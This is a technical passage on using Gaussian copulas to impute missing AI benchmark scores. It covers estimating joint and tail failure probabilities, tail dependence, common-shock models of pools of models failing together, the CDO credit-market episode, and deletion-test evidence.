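A table filled with conditional means can't be used to count extremes. In the worked example, the model's latent score on benchmark 3 is normally distributed with mean 0.417 and standard deviation 0.711, so it has about a 0.8% chance of falling below −1.28, the cutoff for the bottom 10%. Among 10,000 models with the same two known scores, about 85 should be in the bottom 10% on benchmark 3, but the filled table would show none because it places them all at the 66th percentile.

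The error is smaller across a population of models with different known scores, but it remains. With the example's correlations, conditional means on benchmark 3 have a standard deviation of 0.70 instead of 1, so only 3.4% of them fall below the cutoff for the bottom 10%.

The remedy is to draw the missing normal scores at random from the distribution with mean μ and covariance *V*, convert them to benchmark scores and repeat many times. When a model has several missing scores, we have to draw them together. For benchmarks 3 and 4, *V* has variances of 0.506 and a covariance of 0.306, which is a conditional correlation of 0.604. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent standard normal numbers, a joint draw is

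$$z_3=0.417+0.711\,e_1,\qquad z_4=0.417+0.711\,(0.604\,e_1+0.797\,e_2).$$

Here are the expected counts for 10,000 models with these two known scores:

| Method of filling | Bottom 10% on benchmark 3 | Bottom 10% on both 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional means | 0 | 0 |
| Separate draw for each benchmark | 85 | fewer than 1 |
| Joint draws | 85 | 15 |

Drawing scores separately for each benchmark gives the right distribution for each one but underestimates joint failures by a factor of about 20. Estimating rare events also takes many draws. If the probability of joint failure is 0.15%, 100,000 draws give about 150 joint failures, with a relative standard error of about 8%.

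In multiple imputation, statisticians produce several randomly completed tables, run the intended analysis on each and combine the results. Zhao and Udell's package can do this or fill in a single value for each missing score.

All of these draws treat *R* as known. EM returns only one matrix, even when each pair of benchmarks shares only eight models, and extremes are much more sensitive to *R* than averages are. If benchmark 3 had correlations of 0.4 with both known benchmarks, instead of 0.6 and 0.7, the filled score would drop only from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but the chance of a bottom-10% score would rise from 0.8% to 3.7%. A realistic probability therefore requires averaging over the plausible matrices. One way to get them is bootstrapping, which refits the copula on resampled sets of models. Ding and Song instead compute standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood.

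### Tied scores and floors

The E-step above needs an exact normal score for each known result, but a tied result gives only an interval, such as "below 0.18" for the models that score zero in the earlier example. The E-step must also estimate the mean and variance of the normal score for each tied result, using the interval and the model's other results.

For one such score, there is a formula. If the other results predict a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the score lies between *a* and *b*, its expected value is

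$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)-\phi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)-\Phi(\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},\quad \beta=\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. Take a model with a score of zero whose other results predict a normal score of 0.417 with a standard deviation of 0.711. Knowing that the true value is below 0.18 lowers the expectation to −0.31. For a weaker model with a predicted score of −1, the same zero changes little, and the expectation is −1.08. Giving tied models their average rank would have put both at −0.50.

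Models with many tied scores are harder to handle because the exact calculation requires an integral with one dimension per tied score, for every model in every round. Zhao and Udell approximate it by updating one score at a time, holding the others at their latest expected values. They also set the conditional covariances between different tied scores to zero. This approximation is accurate when the known results leave those scores nearly independent. It is less accurate when a model is at the floor on several similar benchmarks, which is the case that matters for joint failures.

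Christoffersen, Clements and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotically Exact and Fast Gaussian Copula Models for Imputation of Mixed Data Types*, object that the approximation can be imprecise and even biased. They evaluate the integrals with quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use sample points spread more evenly than random ones. Users can make the error as small as they like by adding points. In their simulations, this method improved the estimated correlations and the filled-in values.

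By default, Zhao and Udell's package treats a column as continuous, rather than as containing ties, only if the most common value makes up less than 10% of the entries. This rule suits long tables better than score tables, because a benchmark with ten or fewer scores can never meet it, even if all the scores are different. The filtered table of public scores includes columns this short, so anyone fitting it with this package should set the column types by hand.

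### Using only the order of the scores

Hoff (2008), in *Extending the rank likelihood for semiparametric copula estimation*, avoids normal scores because heavy ties distort them badly. Hoff calculates that when one of two variables takes only two equally common values, the correlation of normal scores is about 80% of the true one. An increasing conversion guarantees only that a model with a higher score on a benchmark also has a higher hidden normal value. Hoff therefore treats the ordering as the data and considers its probability under each possible *R*. This probability, which Hoff calls the extended rank likelihood, does not depend on the distribution of scores on each benchmark.

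There is no simple formula for the best *R*, so Hoff uses a Gibbs sampler, which draws each unknown in turn given the current values of all the others:

1. For each known score, draw a hidden normal value between the values of the models that scored just below and just above. Models with the same score have no order between them.
2. For each missing score, draw a value with no such limits.
3. Draw a new covariance matrix given all these values, and rescale it to a correlation matrix.

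After many thousands of rounds, the draws describe the range of matrices compatible with the data. The tail probabilities above require this range, which EM doesn't supply. The sampler takes extra computing time, and the user has to judge when it has run long enough. *Multiple Imputation Using Gaussian Copulas* (Hollenbach, Bojinov and colleagues, 2014) applies Hoff's method to missing data in the social sciences.

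### Pairs of benchmarks with no shared models

Some correlations can't be learned from the data with any algorithm. In a study of 226 children with kidney disease that Ding and Song describe, every child had an anxiety score, 107 had pain scores and 117 had fatigue scores, but none had both pain and fatigue scores. Similarly, there is often no model with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, though a few long-lived tests cover all the models.

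The estimated correlations were 0.68 between anxiety and pain and 0.51 between anxiety and fatigue. Given these two values, the correlation matrix is valid for any correlation between pain and fatigue from −0.28 to 0.98. The likelihood is the same across this range, so the value EM returns with an unrestricted matrix would depend on its starting value.

Ding and Song resolve this by assuming that neighbouring measures have correlation γ and that anxiety and fatigue, which are two steps apart, have correlation γ². They estimate γ at 0.685, with a standard error of 0.04. That error doesn't account for the possibility that the pattern is wrong, which the study's data can't test. For an unrestricted matrix, Ding and Song average products only over rows with both scores, which brings back the risk of contradictory correlations.

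### Low-rank and shrunken matrices

Score tables have no natural order of neighbours, but they may have a few underlying abilities. In the low-rank copula of Zhao and Udell, a model has *k* hidden abilities *t*, and its normal score on benchmark *j* is

$$z_j=w_j\cdot t+\varepsilon_j,$$

where the weights $w_j$ describe how much the benchmark depends on each ability and $\varepsilon_j$ is independent noise with variance σ². EM now treats the abilities as missing data too. The E-step estimates each model's abilities from its known scores, with their remaining uncertainty. The M-step regresses each benchmark's known scores on those abilities to update the weights, estimates σ² from what is left over and rescales so that every normal score has a variance of 1. The weights must not all start at zero, because the regression would then return zero forever.

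Zhao and Udell designed the low-rank version for speed. The computation per round grows with the cube of the number of columns in ordinary EM, but only in proportion to the number of columns in the low-rank version, which can therefore handle thousands of them. Either version can handle a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but the low-rank version has fewer parameters to estimate. When two benchmarks share no models, it can also infer their correlation from how each correlates with the other benchmarks.

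This factor model is unusually strict, however, because all benchmarks share the same σ². The abilities must therefore explain the same fraction of the variation on a noisy 30-question test as on one with thousands of questions. With a single ability, every pair of benchmarks would have the same correlation, apart from its sign. Giving each benchmark its own noise variance removes this restriction and adds one parameter per benchmark.

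Shrinkage is a milder alternative that keeps all 8,778 correlations but pulls them toward a simpler matrix. Kertel and Pauly describe building it into the M-step either by subtracting a penalty for implausible matrices from the likelihood or by giving *R* a prior distribution and taking the most probable matrix. With a common choice of prior, this is like adding invented models whose scores on different benchmarks are unrelated. Adding 28 of them to 84 real ones reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.6.

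Shrinking the correlations can improve the filled-in scores when the estimates are noisy, but it also lowers the estimated chance of joint extremes. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance that a model is in the bottom tenth on both benchmarks is 5.6%, and at 0.6 it is 3.9%. A researcher who chooses the amount of shrinkage by how well it predicts single scores may therefore underestimate joint failures.

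### When the known scores misrepresent a benchmark

The steps so far estimate each benchmark's distribution from its known scores. EM can estimate *R* correctly when scores are missing at random, but, as Zhao and Udell note, only if those distributions are correct, which generally requires scores to be missing completely at random.

Scores are missing at random, as in the earlier example, when a leaderboard runs a hard benchmark only on models that do well on a cheap one. If only the top half of the models qualify and the true correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.8, a hard-benchmark score equal to the median for all models ranks at only the 20th percentile among the tested models, because most of the models that would have scored lower were never tested.

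An untested model with a normal score of −1 on the cheap benchmark has an expected normal score of −0.8 on the hard one, which is the 21st percentile of all models. If we look up the 21st percentile among only the tested models, we get a score slightly above the median for all models. The filled-in score is far too high even though the correlation is correct.

In practice, the correlation would be wrong too. The conversion gives the tested models an average normal score of 0 on the hard benchmark, when their true average is 0.64. The algorithm above holds every column's mean at zero, so the tested models appear well above average on one benchmark but only average on the other, and the estimated correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.38. With both errors, the filled-in score for the untested model is at about the 63rd percentile of all models instead of the 21st. Estimating each column's mean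 as well would keep the correlation close to 0.8. In Kertel and Pauly's simulations, distributions taken from the known scores were badly off while the correlations stayed nearly right, so the size of the correlation error depends on details such as whether the means are estimated.

Feldman and Kowal (2022), in *Nonparametric Copula Models for Multivariate, Mixed, and Missing Data*, make the same criticism of Hoff's approach. The rank likelihood can estimate *R* without the benchmarks' distributions, but filling in a missing score still requires that benchmark's distribution, which is usually taken from the known scores. Feldman and Kowal instead use an adjusted distribution that converges to the true one when scores are missing at random.

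Kertel and Pauly estimate the distributions and the correlations together. They describe each column's distribution as an average of 15 normal curves with a fixed width and adjustable centres, and then alternate:

1. Fit the curves to the known scores, and start *R* at the identity matrix.
2. Update *R* with an EM step, using the current curves to convert scores to normal scores.
3. Draw random values for the missing scores, given the known ones.
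4. Move the centres of the curves to fit the known and drawn scores, taking *R* into account, and return to step 2.

In the example, step 3 would give the untested models mostly low scores on the hard benchmark. Step 4 would then shift the benchmark's estimated distribution down, which would correct the tested models' normal scores and, through them, the next estimate of *R*. Kertel and Pauly argue that Ding and Song's algorithm leaves out this feedback because it treats the estimates of the distribution and *R* as separable.

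With two columns and 100 rows, the method took about a minute, over a hundred times as long as the version that uses only the known scores. Kertel and Pauly tested it on at most three columns. Normal curves also extend below 0 and above 100, so percentage scores would first need a transformation such as the logit. The corrected lower half of the hard benchmark's distribution is still an extrapolation that relies on the Gaussian copula holding there.

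The advantage of Ding and Song's algorithm is that it can use a regression to make a column's average depend on known characteristics of the models. The copula then describes only what the regression leaves unexplained. Including release date in the regression would remove much of the correlation that comes only from comparing old models with new ones.

None of these methods corrects for developers who withhold bad results, because scores are then not missing at random. *Gaussian Copula Models for Nonignorable Missing Data Using Auxiliary Marginal Quantiles* (2024) proves that *R* can still be recovered if every column's true distribution is known from another source, and that much less information can be enough. For example, an institute that had confidentially tested all models on a safety benchmark could publish a few percentiles of the results without naming any model. The proof assumes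 that the scores and the indicators of which scores are missing jointly follow a Gaussian copula, so it replaces the missing-at-random assumption with one about how developers' decisions to publish relate to the results.

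## What zero tail dependence implies for joint extremes

The standard reason to distrust a Gaussian copula's estimates of joint extremes is that it has no tail dependence. To measure tail dependence, take the models in the bottom fraction *u* on one benchmark and find the share of them that are also in the bottom *u* on another. The lower tail-dependence coefficient is the value this share approaches as *u* shrinks to zero. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are a model's percentiles on the two benchmarks and *C* is their copula, then

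$$\lambda_L=\lim_{u\to0}P(U_2\le u\mid U_1\le u)=\lim_{u\to0}\frac{C(u,u)}{u}.$$

The upper coefficient is the corresponding limit for the best scores:

$$\lambda_U=\lim_{u\to1}\frac{1-2u+C(u,u)}{1-u}.$$

Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. They depend only on the copula, so rescaling a benchmark doesn't change them. Reversing both variables swaps the two coefficients (*Sibuya copulas*, 2010), so joint failures move from the lower tail to the upper tail when a leaderboard switches from accuracy to error rate.

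### Why the Gaussian copula has none

Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that two variables with a bivariate normal distribution have a tail-dependence coefficient of zero at any correlation below 1. To see why, take a model with a very low normal score *t* on one benchmark. Its expected score on the other is ρ*t*, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. To score below *t* there too, it must fall short of that expectation by

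$$\frac{(1-\rho)|t|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}=|t|\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.8, this is a third of |*t*|. A model at −3 on one benchmark needs a shortfall of one standard deviation on the other, which has a 16% chance. At −6 it needs two, which has a 2.3% chance, and at −12 it needs four, with a chance of 0.003%. The coefficient is twice the limit of this chance, so it is zero.

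A zero coefficient is not the same as independence in the tail. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that the term linking the two variables in the normal density does not disappear as both become extreme. Slides from ETH Zurich's RiskLab summarize the theorem by saying that far enough out, extreme events "occur fairly independently", which is easy to misread as full independence.

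The speed of the decline shows how much dependence remains. The joint normal density at (*t*, *t*) is proportional to $\exp(-t^2/(1+\rho))$, while *u* itself shrinks roughly like $\exp(-t^2/2)$. Combining the two gives

$$C(u,u)\approx u^{2/(1+\rho)},$$

apart from a factor that changes slowly. With no correlation the exponent is 2, which is independence. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.11, so the joint probability falls almost as slowly as *u*. The share of the worst models on one benchmark that are also among the worst on the other does go to zero, but it does not drop below 1% until *u* is around one in 100 trillion.

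The coefficient is zero for every Gaussian copula, so statisticians often report a second number with it. *Bridging Asymptotic Independence and Dependence in Spatial Extremes Using Gaussian Scale Mixtures* (2016) writes the coefficient as χ and pairs it with $\bar\chi$, which measures how quickly the joint tail shrinks. For a Gaussian copula, $\bar\chi$ equals ρ.

All these measures use the same cutoff for both variables, but in some copulas extremes cluster more strongly where the cutoffs differ. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, prove that equal cutoffs give the strongest clustering in the Gaussian case. Zero tail dependence does not require an exactly normal shape, and according to *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009), it persists under quite severe deformations of a distribution.

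### The Student-t and Clayton copulas

The Student-t copula adds one step to the Gaussian construction. After drawing a model's correlated normal scores, we divide all of them by the same random number, $\sqrt{W/\nu}$, where *W* has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When *W* happens to be small, all the model's values move away from zero together, which produces joint extremes. The tail-dependence coefficient, as listed in the software documentation on Quantargo, is

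$$\lambda=2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $t_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the argument is −1.29 and the coefficient is 0.25. It rises to 0.49 at a correlation of 0.8. Even at zero correlation it is 0.08, because all of a model's scores share one value of *W*. With 10 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient is only 0.08, and as the degrees of freedom grow the copula becomes Gaussian.

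A t copula has the same tail dependence coefficient in both tails, so one that raises the probability of joint failures also raises the probability of joint successes equally.

*Bridging Asymptotic Independence and Dependence* proves that a shared random scale creates tail dependence only if the scale has a heavy tail, one that shrinks like a power law. If the tail shrinks faster, as in the Weibull family, the tail dependence coefficient stays at zero.

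The Clayton copula links only the low extremes. For two variables it is

$$C(u,v)=\left(u^{-\theta}+v^{-\theta}-1\right)^{-1/\theta},\qquad \theta>0.$$

Setting *v* = *u* and dividing by *u* gives $(2-u^{\theta})^{-1/\theta}$, which approaches $2^{-1/\theta}$ as *u* goes to zero. The lower tail coefficient is therefore 0.25 for θ = 0.5 and 0.71 for θ = 2. The upper coefficient is always zero. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) shows that if we keep only the observations from a t distribution that lie below a joint threshold, a Clayton copula approximates the dependence that remains as we lower the threshold.

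### How much the choice matters at ordinary cutoffs

The table gives the probability that a model is in the bottom group on both of two benchmarks, under Gaussian copulas and under t copulas with 4 degrees of freedom. The joint probability at the one-in-100-trillion level has no practical use.

| Bottom group | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0.5 | Gaussian, ρ = 0.8 | t, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
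| 10% | 3.24% | 3.84% | 5.62% | 6.04% |
| 5% | 1.22% | 1.69% | 2.48% | 2.84% |
| 1% | 0.129% | 0.288% | 0.377% | 0.523% |
| 0.1% | 0.0054% | 0.026% | 0.026% | 0.050% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the t copula's joint probability is 7% higher than the Gaussian one for the bottom tenth, 15% higher for the bottom twentieth and 90% higher for the bottom thousandth. The gap is wider at a correlation of 0.5, where the t copula's joint probability for the bottom thousandth is almost five times the Gaussian one. The objection to the Gaussian copula is therefore strongest for very rare events and moderate correlations.

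An error in the correlation can matter as much as the choice of copula. In the last row, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 and a t copula with a correlation of 0.5 give the same probability, 0.026%. In the bottom 5%, raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 doubles the joint probability, while switching to the t copula at either correlation adds less than 40%. When only eight models have scores on both benchmarks, that is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.8, so the uncertainty in *R* matters more than the choice between these two copulas except far out in the tail.

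A researcher would need about 15,000 models with scores on both benchmarks to tell the copulas apart by counting joint failures, even if the correlation were known exactly. That is the sample needed to distinguish a joint failure rate of 2.48% from one of 2.84% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Smola's largest score table has 5,452 models.

The Clayton copula differs more from the Gaussian. The two can be compared at the same overall dependence, measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A Clayton copula with θ = 2 and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.71 both have a tau of 0.5. The chance of being in the bottom 5% on both benchmarks is 3.5% under the Clayton copula and 2.0% under the Gaussian. About 800 models would be enough to detect that difference.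 If low scores on two benchmarks coincide much more consistently than high scores do, a Gaussian copula could be substantially wrong even at the 5% level.

### Zero tail dependence in pairs but not in threes

The tail dependence coefficient describes only two variables at a time. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) gives a family of three-variable Gaussian copulas in which every pair has zero tail dependence, but the three variables together do not always become independent in the extremes.

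Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with benchmark 3. For a model that scores *t* on both of the first two, the expected normal score on benchmark 3 is

$$\frac{2\times0.85}{1+0.6}\,t=1.06\,t.$$

The model's expected result on benchmark 3 is even more extreme than its results on the other two. As *t* falls, the chance that a model scoring below *t* on those two also scores below *t* on benchmark 3 rises toward 1, even though each pair of benchmarks has a tail dependence coefficient of zero. This can happen in a score table when one broad benchmark measures what two narrower ones have in common.

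*On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) finds that how fast joint probabilities shrink depends on the whole correlation matrix and on which combination of extremes is considered. For *m* benchmarks with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the exponent on *u* is *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the exponent is 1.11 for two benchmarks and 1.22 for ten, and it stays below 1.25 however many benchmarks are included.

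### A fixed cutoff and ever more variables

Someone who asks whether all 67 models in a pool will miss the same question is taking a different limit. The failure rate of each model stays fixed, at 5% for example, while the number of models grows. Tail dependence has little bearing on this limit. For *m* variables with a common cutoff, the Clayton copula gives

$$C(u,\dots,u)=\left(m\,u^{-\theta}-m+1\right)^{-1/\theta}.$$

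With θ = 2 and *u* = 0.05, $u^{-\theta}$ is 400. The probability that all variables fail together is $799^{-1/2}$, or 0.035, for two variables and $26{,}734^{-1/2}$, or 0.006, for 67. It keeps falling toward zero as the number of variables grows, even though the tail-dependence coefficient is 0.71.

What does keep the probability up is a common shock, a single cause that makes every member of the group fail together. Suppose the shock has probability π and that, without it, each variable fails independently with probability *a*. All *m* then fail with probability

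$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)a^m.$$

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this model for questions that defeat every AI model in a pool. With π = 3.51% and *a* = 1.54%, a single variable fails with probability 0.0351 + 0.9649 × 0.0154 = 5%, and two fail together with probability 3.5%. These are the same values as for the Clayton copula above. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.94 between every pair matches them too, so the three models differ only in what they imply for larger groups:

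| Number of variables | Gaussian | Clayton, θ = 2 | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 67 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.5% |

Although the Clayton copula has strong tail dependence and the Gaussian copula has none, the Clayton copula gives a lower chance of total failure. Replacing a Gaussian copula with a tail-dependent one therefore does not always correct an underestimate of joint failures.

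In all three models, the variables fail independently with some probability *P* once we know the value of a hidden cause. The chance that all *m* fail is the average of $P^m$ over the possible values of the cause. As *m* grows, $P^m$ goes to zero unless *P* is exactly 1. In the Gaussian case, the hidden cause is a shared normal factor, and whatever its value, each variable has some chance of not failing, so *P* is always below 1. The same holds for the Clayton copula, whose hidden cause is a gamma-distributed random quantity. Only the common shock model has a positive probability that *P* = 1.

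Chen proves that the ratio of the common-shock probability to that of a Gaussian copula matched on pairs grows without limit as models are added to the pool. Chen attributes this to the Gaussian copula's zero tail dependence, but the proof requires only that *P* stay below 1. Elsewhere Chen explicitly attributes the effect to the common cause, "not tail dependence per se". In Chen's simulation with 53 variables, a Gaussian model underestimated the joint failures of a Clayton copula by a factor of four and those of a common-shock model by a factor of more than ten million. Both factors are inflated because the simulation used the ordinary correlation of right-or-wrong outcomes, while the copula requires the higher tetrachoric correlation.

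Joint failure at a fixed cutoff can also persist as benchmarks are added, even with zero tail dependence. For example, the same 5% of models might make up the bottom 5% on every benchmark, with their order within that group random and independent across benchmarks. A randomly chosen model then has a 5% chance of being in the bottom 5% on all benchmarks, however many there are. But a model in the bottom 0.5% on one benchmark has only a 10% chance of being in the bottom 0.5% on another, and for the bottom 0.05% the chance is 1%. This chance approaches zero as the cutoff does, so the tail-dependence coefficient is zero.

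### Why pairwise correlations cannot settle the matter

A Gaussian copula uses only pairwise correlations, and these do not determine how often three or more variables fail together. Chen illustrates this with three models that each get half of the questions wrong, where each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Here are two ways to produce those figures, with independence for comparison:

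| Number of models wrong | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Exactly two | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Every pair is uncorrelated in all three columns, yet the all-wrong rate is 0, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the column. A Gaussian copula would give 1/8 for all three, because uncorrelated variables are independent under that model.

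High correlations narrow the range but leave it wide. Suppose three benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, so that 5.6% of models are in the bottom tenth on both benchmarks in any pair. The share in the bottom tenth on all three cannot exceed 5.6%. It also cannot be below 1.2%, because each benchmark's bottom tenth contains only 10% of models and must fit two overlaps of 5.6%. Any share between these limits is compatible with the pairwise shares. The Gaussian copula gives 4.1% because it assumes joint normality.

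The ambiguity remains even if every pairwise probability is known exactly. The only direct way to resolve it is to count how often the whole group fails together, as Chen did in outcome tables for pools of up to 67 models.

### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

The best-known dispute about joint extremes under a Gaussian copula concerns collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on their payments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after defaults have wiped out all the tranches below it.

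Correlation between defaults changes the risk to the top tranche without changing the expected number of defaults. For example, each loan in a very large pool might have a 5% chance of default, and the tranche might lose money only if more than 20% of the loans default. Under a Gaussian copula with the same correlation between every pair of loans, the tranche's chance of a loss is then 0.4% at a correlation of 0.1 and 4.3% at 0.3.

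In 2000 David Li published *On Default Correlation*, which used a copula to link the times at which different borrowers default. Banks adopted a version with a single common factor. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) attributes its appeal to a closed formula that gave each tranche's risk quickly enough for pricing and trading.

*Pitfalls and alternatives*, an article by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann in the trade magazine *Risk*, had earlier warned risk managers about relying on correlation. Its introduction describes correlation as "a misleadingly simple linear measure". The RiskLab slides date the longer paper behind the article to 1999 and record that Paul Embrechts spoke on the subject at Columbia University that March.

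Market prices also showed that the model did not fit. A trader could work backwards from a tranche's price to the correlation that would produce it, known as the implied correlation. Implied correlations differed from tranche to tranche, but if one Gaussian copula with one correlation described the pool, every tranche would have the same one. A middle tranche could even have two implied correlations or none, because its risk can first rise and then fall as the correlation increases. Traders moved to "base correlation", which treats each tranche as the difference between two bottom tranches of different sizes and assigns a correlation to each size. Chen finds a similar mismatch in AI results, where the correlation needed to reproduce the all-wrong rate is higher than the correlation measured between pairs of models.

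*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reports that financial institutions wrote down $420 billion of the $621 billion of CDOs issued. The press put much of the blame on Li's formula. *WARNING* (2010) quotes one article's claim that the formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing" the losses, but adds in a footnote that the bad publicity may be misplaced because the literature on credit models was much broader. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (2009) disputes that specialists were unaware of the problem. Its authors had published criticisms of the Gaussian copula and of implied correlation in 2006. The model remained in use after the crisis in its base-correlation form.

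*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) puts more weight on the data, because modellers had estimated the correlations from a short period in which house prices were rising and few borrowers defaulted together. It also considers it unfair to blame only the quantitative analysts. In the tranche example above, using a correlation of 0.1 when the right value is 0.3 understates the chance of a loss by a factor of more than ten, even though the Gaussian form is correct. A copula with tail dependence could also have understated the risk if it had been fitted to the same calm years.

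## Tests on data with cells removed on purpose

Most evidence on how well Gaussian copulas fill gaps comes from experiments in which researchers delete known values, fill them in and compare the results with the originals. These experiments use survey answers, film ratings, medical records and simulated data, not AI benchmark scores. They can still show whether the method works under good conditions and what happens when those conditions do not hold.

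### What a deletion test measures

The simplest measure is the error of the filled-in values. Zhao and Udell divide it by the error from filling every gap with the column's median. A ratio of 1 means that using the other columns did not reduce the error, and 0.8 means that it reduced the error by 20%. If the method also gives intervals, researchers can measure their coverage, which is the share of hidden values that fall inside them.

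Checking the estimated correlations requires simulated data, where the true correlations are known. Researchers usually simulate from a Gaussian copula. This tests whether an algorithm recovers the true correlations when its assumptions hold, but it puts methods that make other assumptions at a disadvantage.

Most of these experiments delete cells at random, so the scores are missing completely at random. Low error in such a test is not evidence that the method works when scores are missing for other reasons. Scoring cells one at a time also does not test whether the method captures the joint distribution of scores.

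### Surveys, films and music

Zhao and Udell compared their EM fit with missForest, which predicts each column from the others with many decision trees, and with several methods that describe a table by a few underlying factors. These are some of the results, as errors relative to the median's:

| Data | Rows × columns | Known values removed | Copula | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, average of five questions | 2,538 × 18 | 75 answers at a time | 0.83 | 0.91 |
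| Film ratings | 6,039 × 207 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Music tags | 3,223 × 67 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Music tags | 3,223 × 67 | 60% | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Lecturer ratings, overall | 1,000 × 5 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Lecturer ratings, by attribute | 1,000 × 5 | 30% | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The copula did best or tied for best in nearly every comparison. The exception was the lecturers' ratings on separate attributes, where missForest was clearly better. On the music tags, the copula's advantage grew as more values were removed, and with 60% removed, the other three methods all did worse than filling in the median. The copula's gains over the median were mostly modest, at 15 to 25%.

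The film ratings look most like a score table because 75.6% of the cells were empty before the test. But they contain far more information about each correlation. If the ratings were spread evenly, about 360 people would have rated both films in an average pair. On the same assumption, only about 4.5 models in the filtered table of public AI scores would have scores on both benchmarks in an average pair.

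Zhao and Udell expect the unrestricted copula to work best on tables with many more rows than columns, and low-rank methods to work well when the two numbers are similar. The filtered score table has 84 rows and 133 columns, so these results are a poor guide to how an unrestricted correlation matrix would perform on it.

Zhao and Udell also ran Hoff's sampler, which fits the same copula by random draws. On the film ratings, its average error was 0.752 stars, compared with 0.579 for EM and 0.702 for the median. Because the model is the same, such a large gap with EM probably comes from the computation. The sampler ran for only 200 rounds, which may have been too few. In a simulation with 15 columns, it filled yes-or-no values more accurately than EM when it had enough time.

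### What converting to normal scores contributes

Zhao and Udell compared their low-rank version with other methods, including probabilistic principal component analysis, which is the same factor model without the conversion to normal scores. That comparison isolates the benefit of the conversion. They simulated tables of 500 rows and 200 columns from a low-rank Gaussian copula with ten factors, and removed 40% of the cells. They left the columns normal in one set of tables and cubed every value in the other.

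With normal columns, the copula's error was 0.347 of the typical size of the hidden values, slightly worse than the rival method's 0.338. These columns needed no conversion, and estimating one from the data added some noise. With cubed columns, the copula's error was 0.517 and the rival method's was 0.690. The conversion therefore adds little error when it is unnecessary and removes a lot when the columns are severely distorted.

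The advantage disappeared on real film ratings. In a larger sample of 2,514 films and 6,040 users, the low-rank copula and two factor methods had similar overall errors. A scale of one to five stars allows little of the kind of distortion that cubing produces.

### Do the stated uncertainties match the errors?

In both simulations, Zhao and Udell's 95% intervals contained 92.7% of the hidden values, so they missed 7.3% instead of 5%. For the cubed data, the competing method's intervals contained 94.3% but were two and a half times as long, because that method assumes a symmetric normal error.

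(The lengths also settle a question about the misprint in the interval formula. With normal columns, the intervals were 1.27 long on average, which implies a standard deviation of 0.325. If the software had used the variance, as printed, the intervals would have covered less than half of the hidden values.)

Zhao and Udell attribute the shortfall in coverage to errors in the estimated distribution of each column. Feldman and Kowal object that the usual procedure fixes each distribution at the observed one and ignores the uncertainty about it. The simulated columns had about 300 known values each, while an average benchmark in the filtered score table has 20. If fills cannot go beyond the observed range, the widest possible interval runs from the lowest known score to the highest. With 20 known scores, a new score falls within that range 19/21 of the time on average if the model's other results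 provide no information, so average coverage for such a model cannot exceed about 90%.

An interval method can have the right overall coverage without distinguishing good fills from bad ones. Zhao and Udell therefore ranked the fills by the reliability the method assigned them and measured the error among the most reliable. The ranking worked in all the simulations. Even in noisy tables of yes-or-no values, the fills ranked as most reliable were almost all correct. The ranking worked less well for continuous values, which are most like benchmark scores.

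On the film ratings, errors were also smaller among fills with high stated reliability. The main alternative was to refit a method ten times, leaving out a tenth of the data each time, and rank the fills that changed least as most reliable. For one of the two factor methods, this ranking did not predict the errors at all. Refitting measures how much a prediction depends on the sample, but the true values can scatter widely around even a very stable prediction.

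### Recovering the true correlations

Christoffersen and colleagues compared their more exact fit with Zhao and Udell's approximation on simulated Gaussian-copula data. Each of the 100 tables had 10,000 rows and 60 columns: 20 continuous, 20 yes-or-no and 20 with five ordered categories. They removed 30% of the cells at random.

| | More exact fit | Zhao and Udell's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the correlation matrix | 0.081 | 0.117 |
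| Wrong fills, yes-or-no columns | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| Root mean squared error, continuous columns | 0.741 | 0.750 |

The approximation's correlation error was 44% higher, but its error on continuous values was only 1% higher. Single-cell tests are therefore a weak check on the correlation matrix, which matters much more for estimating joint extremes than for filling missing scores.

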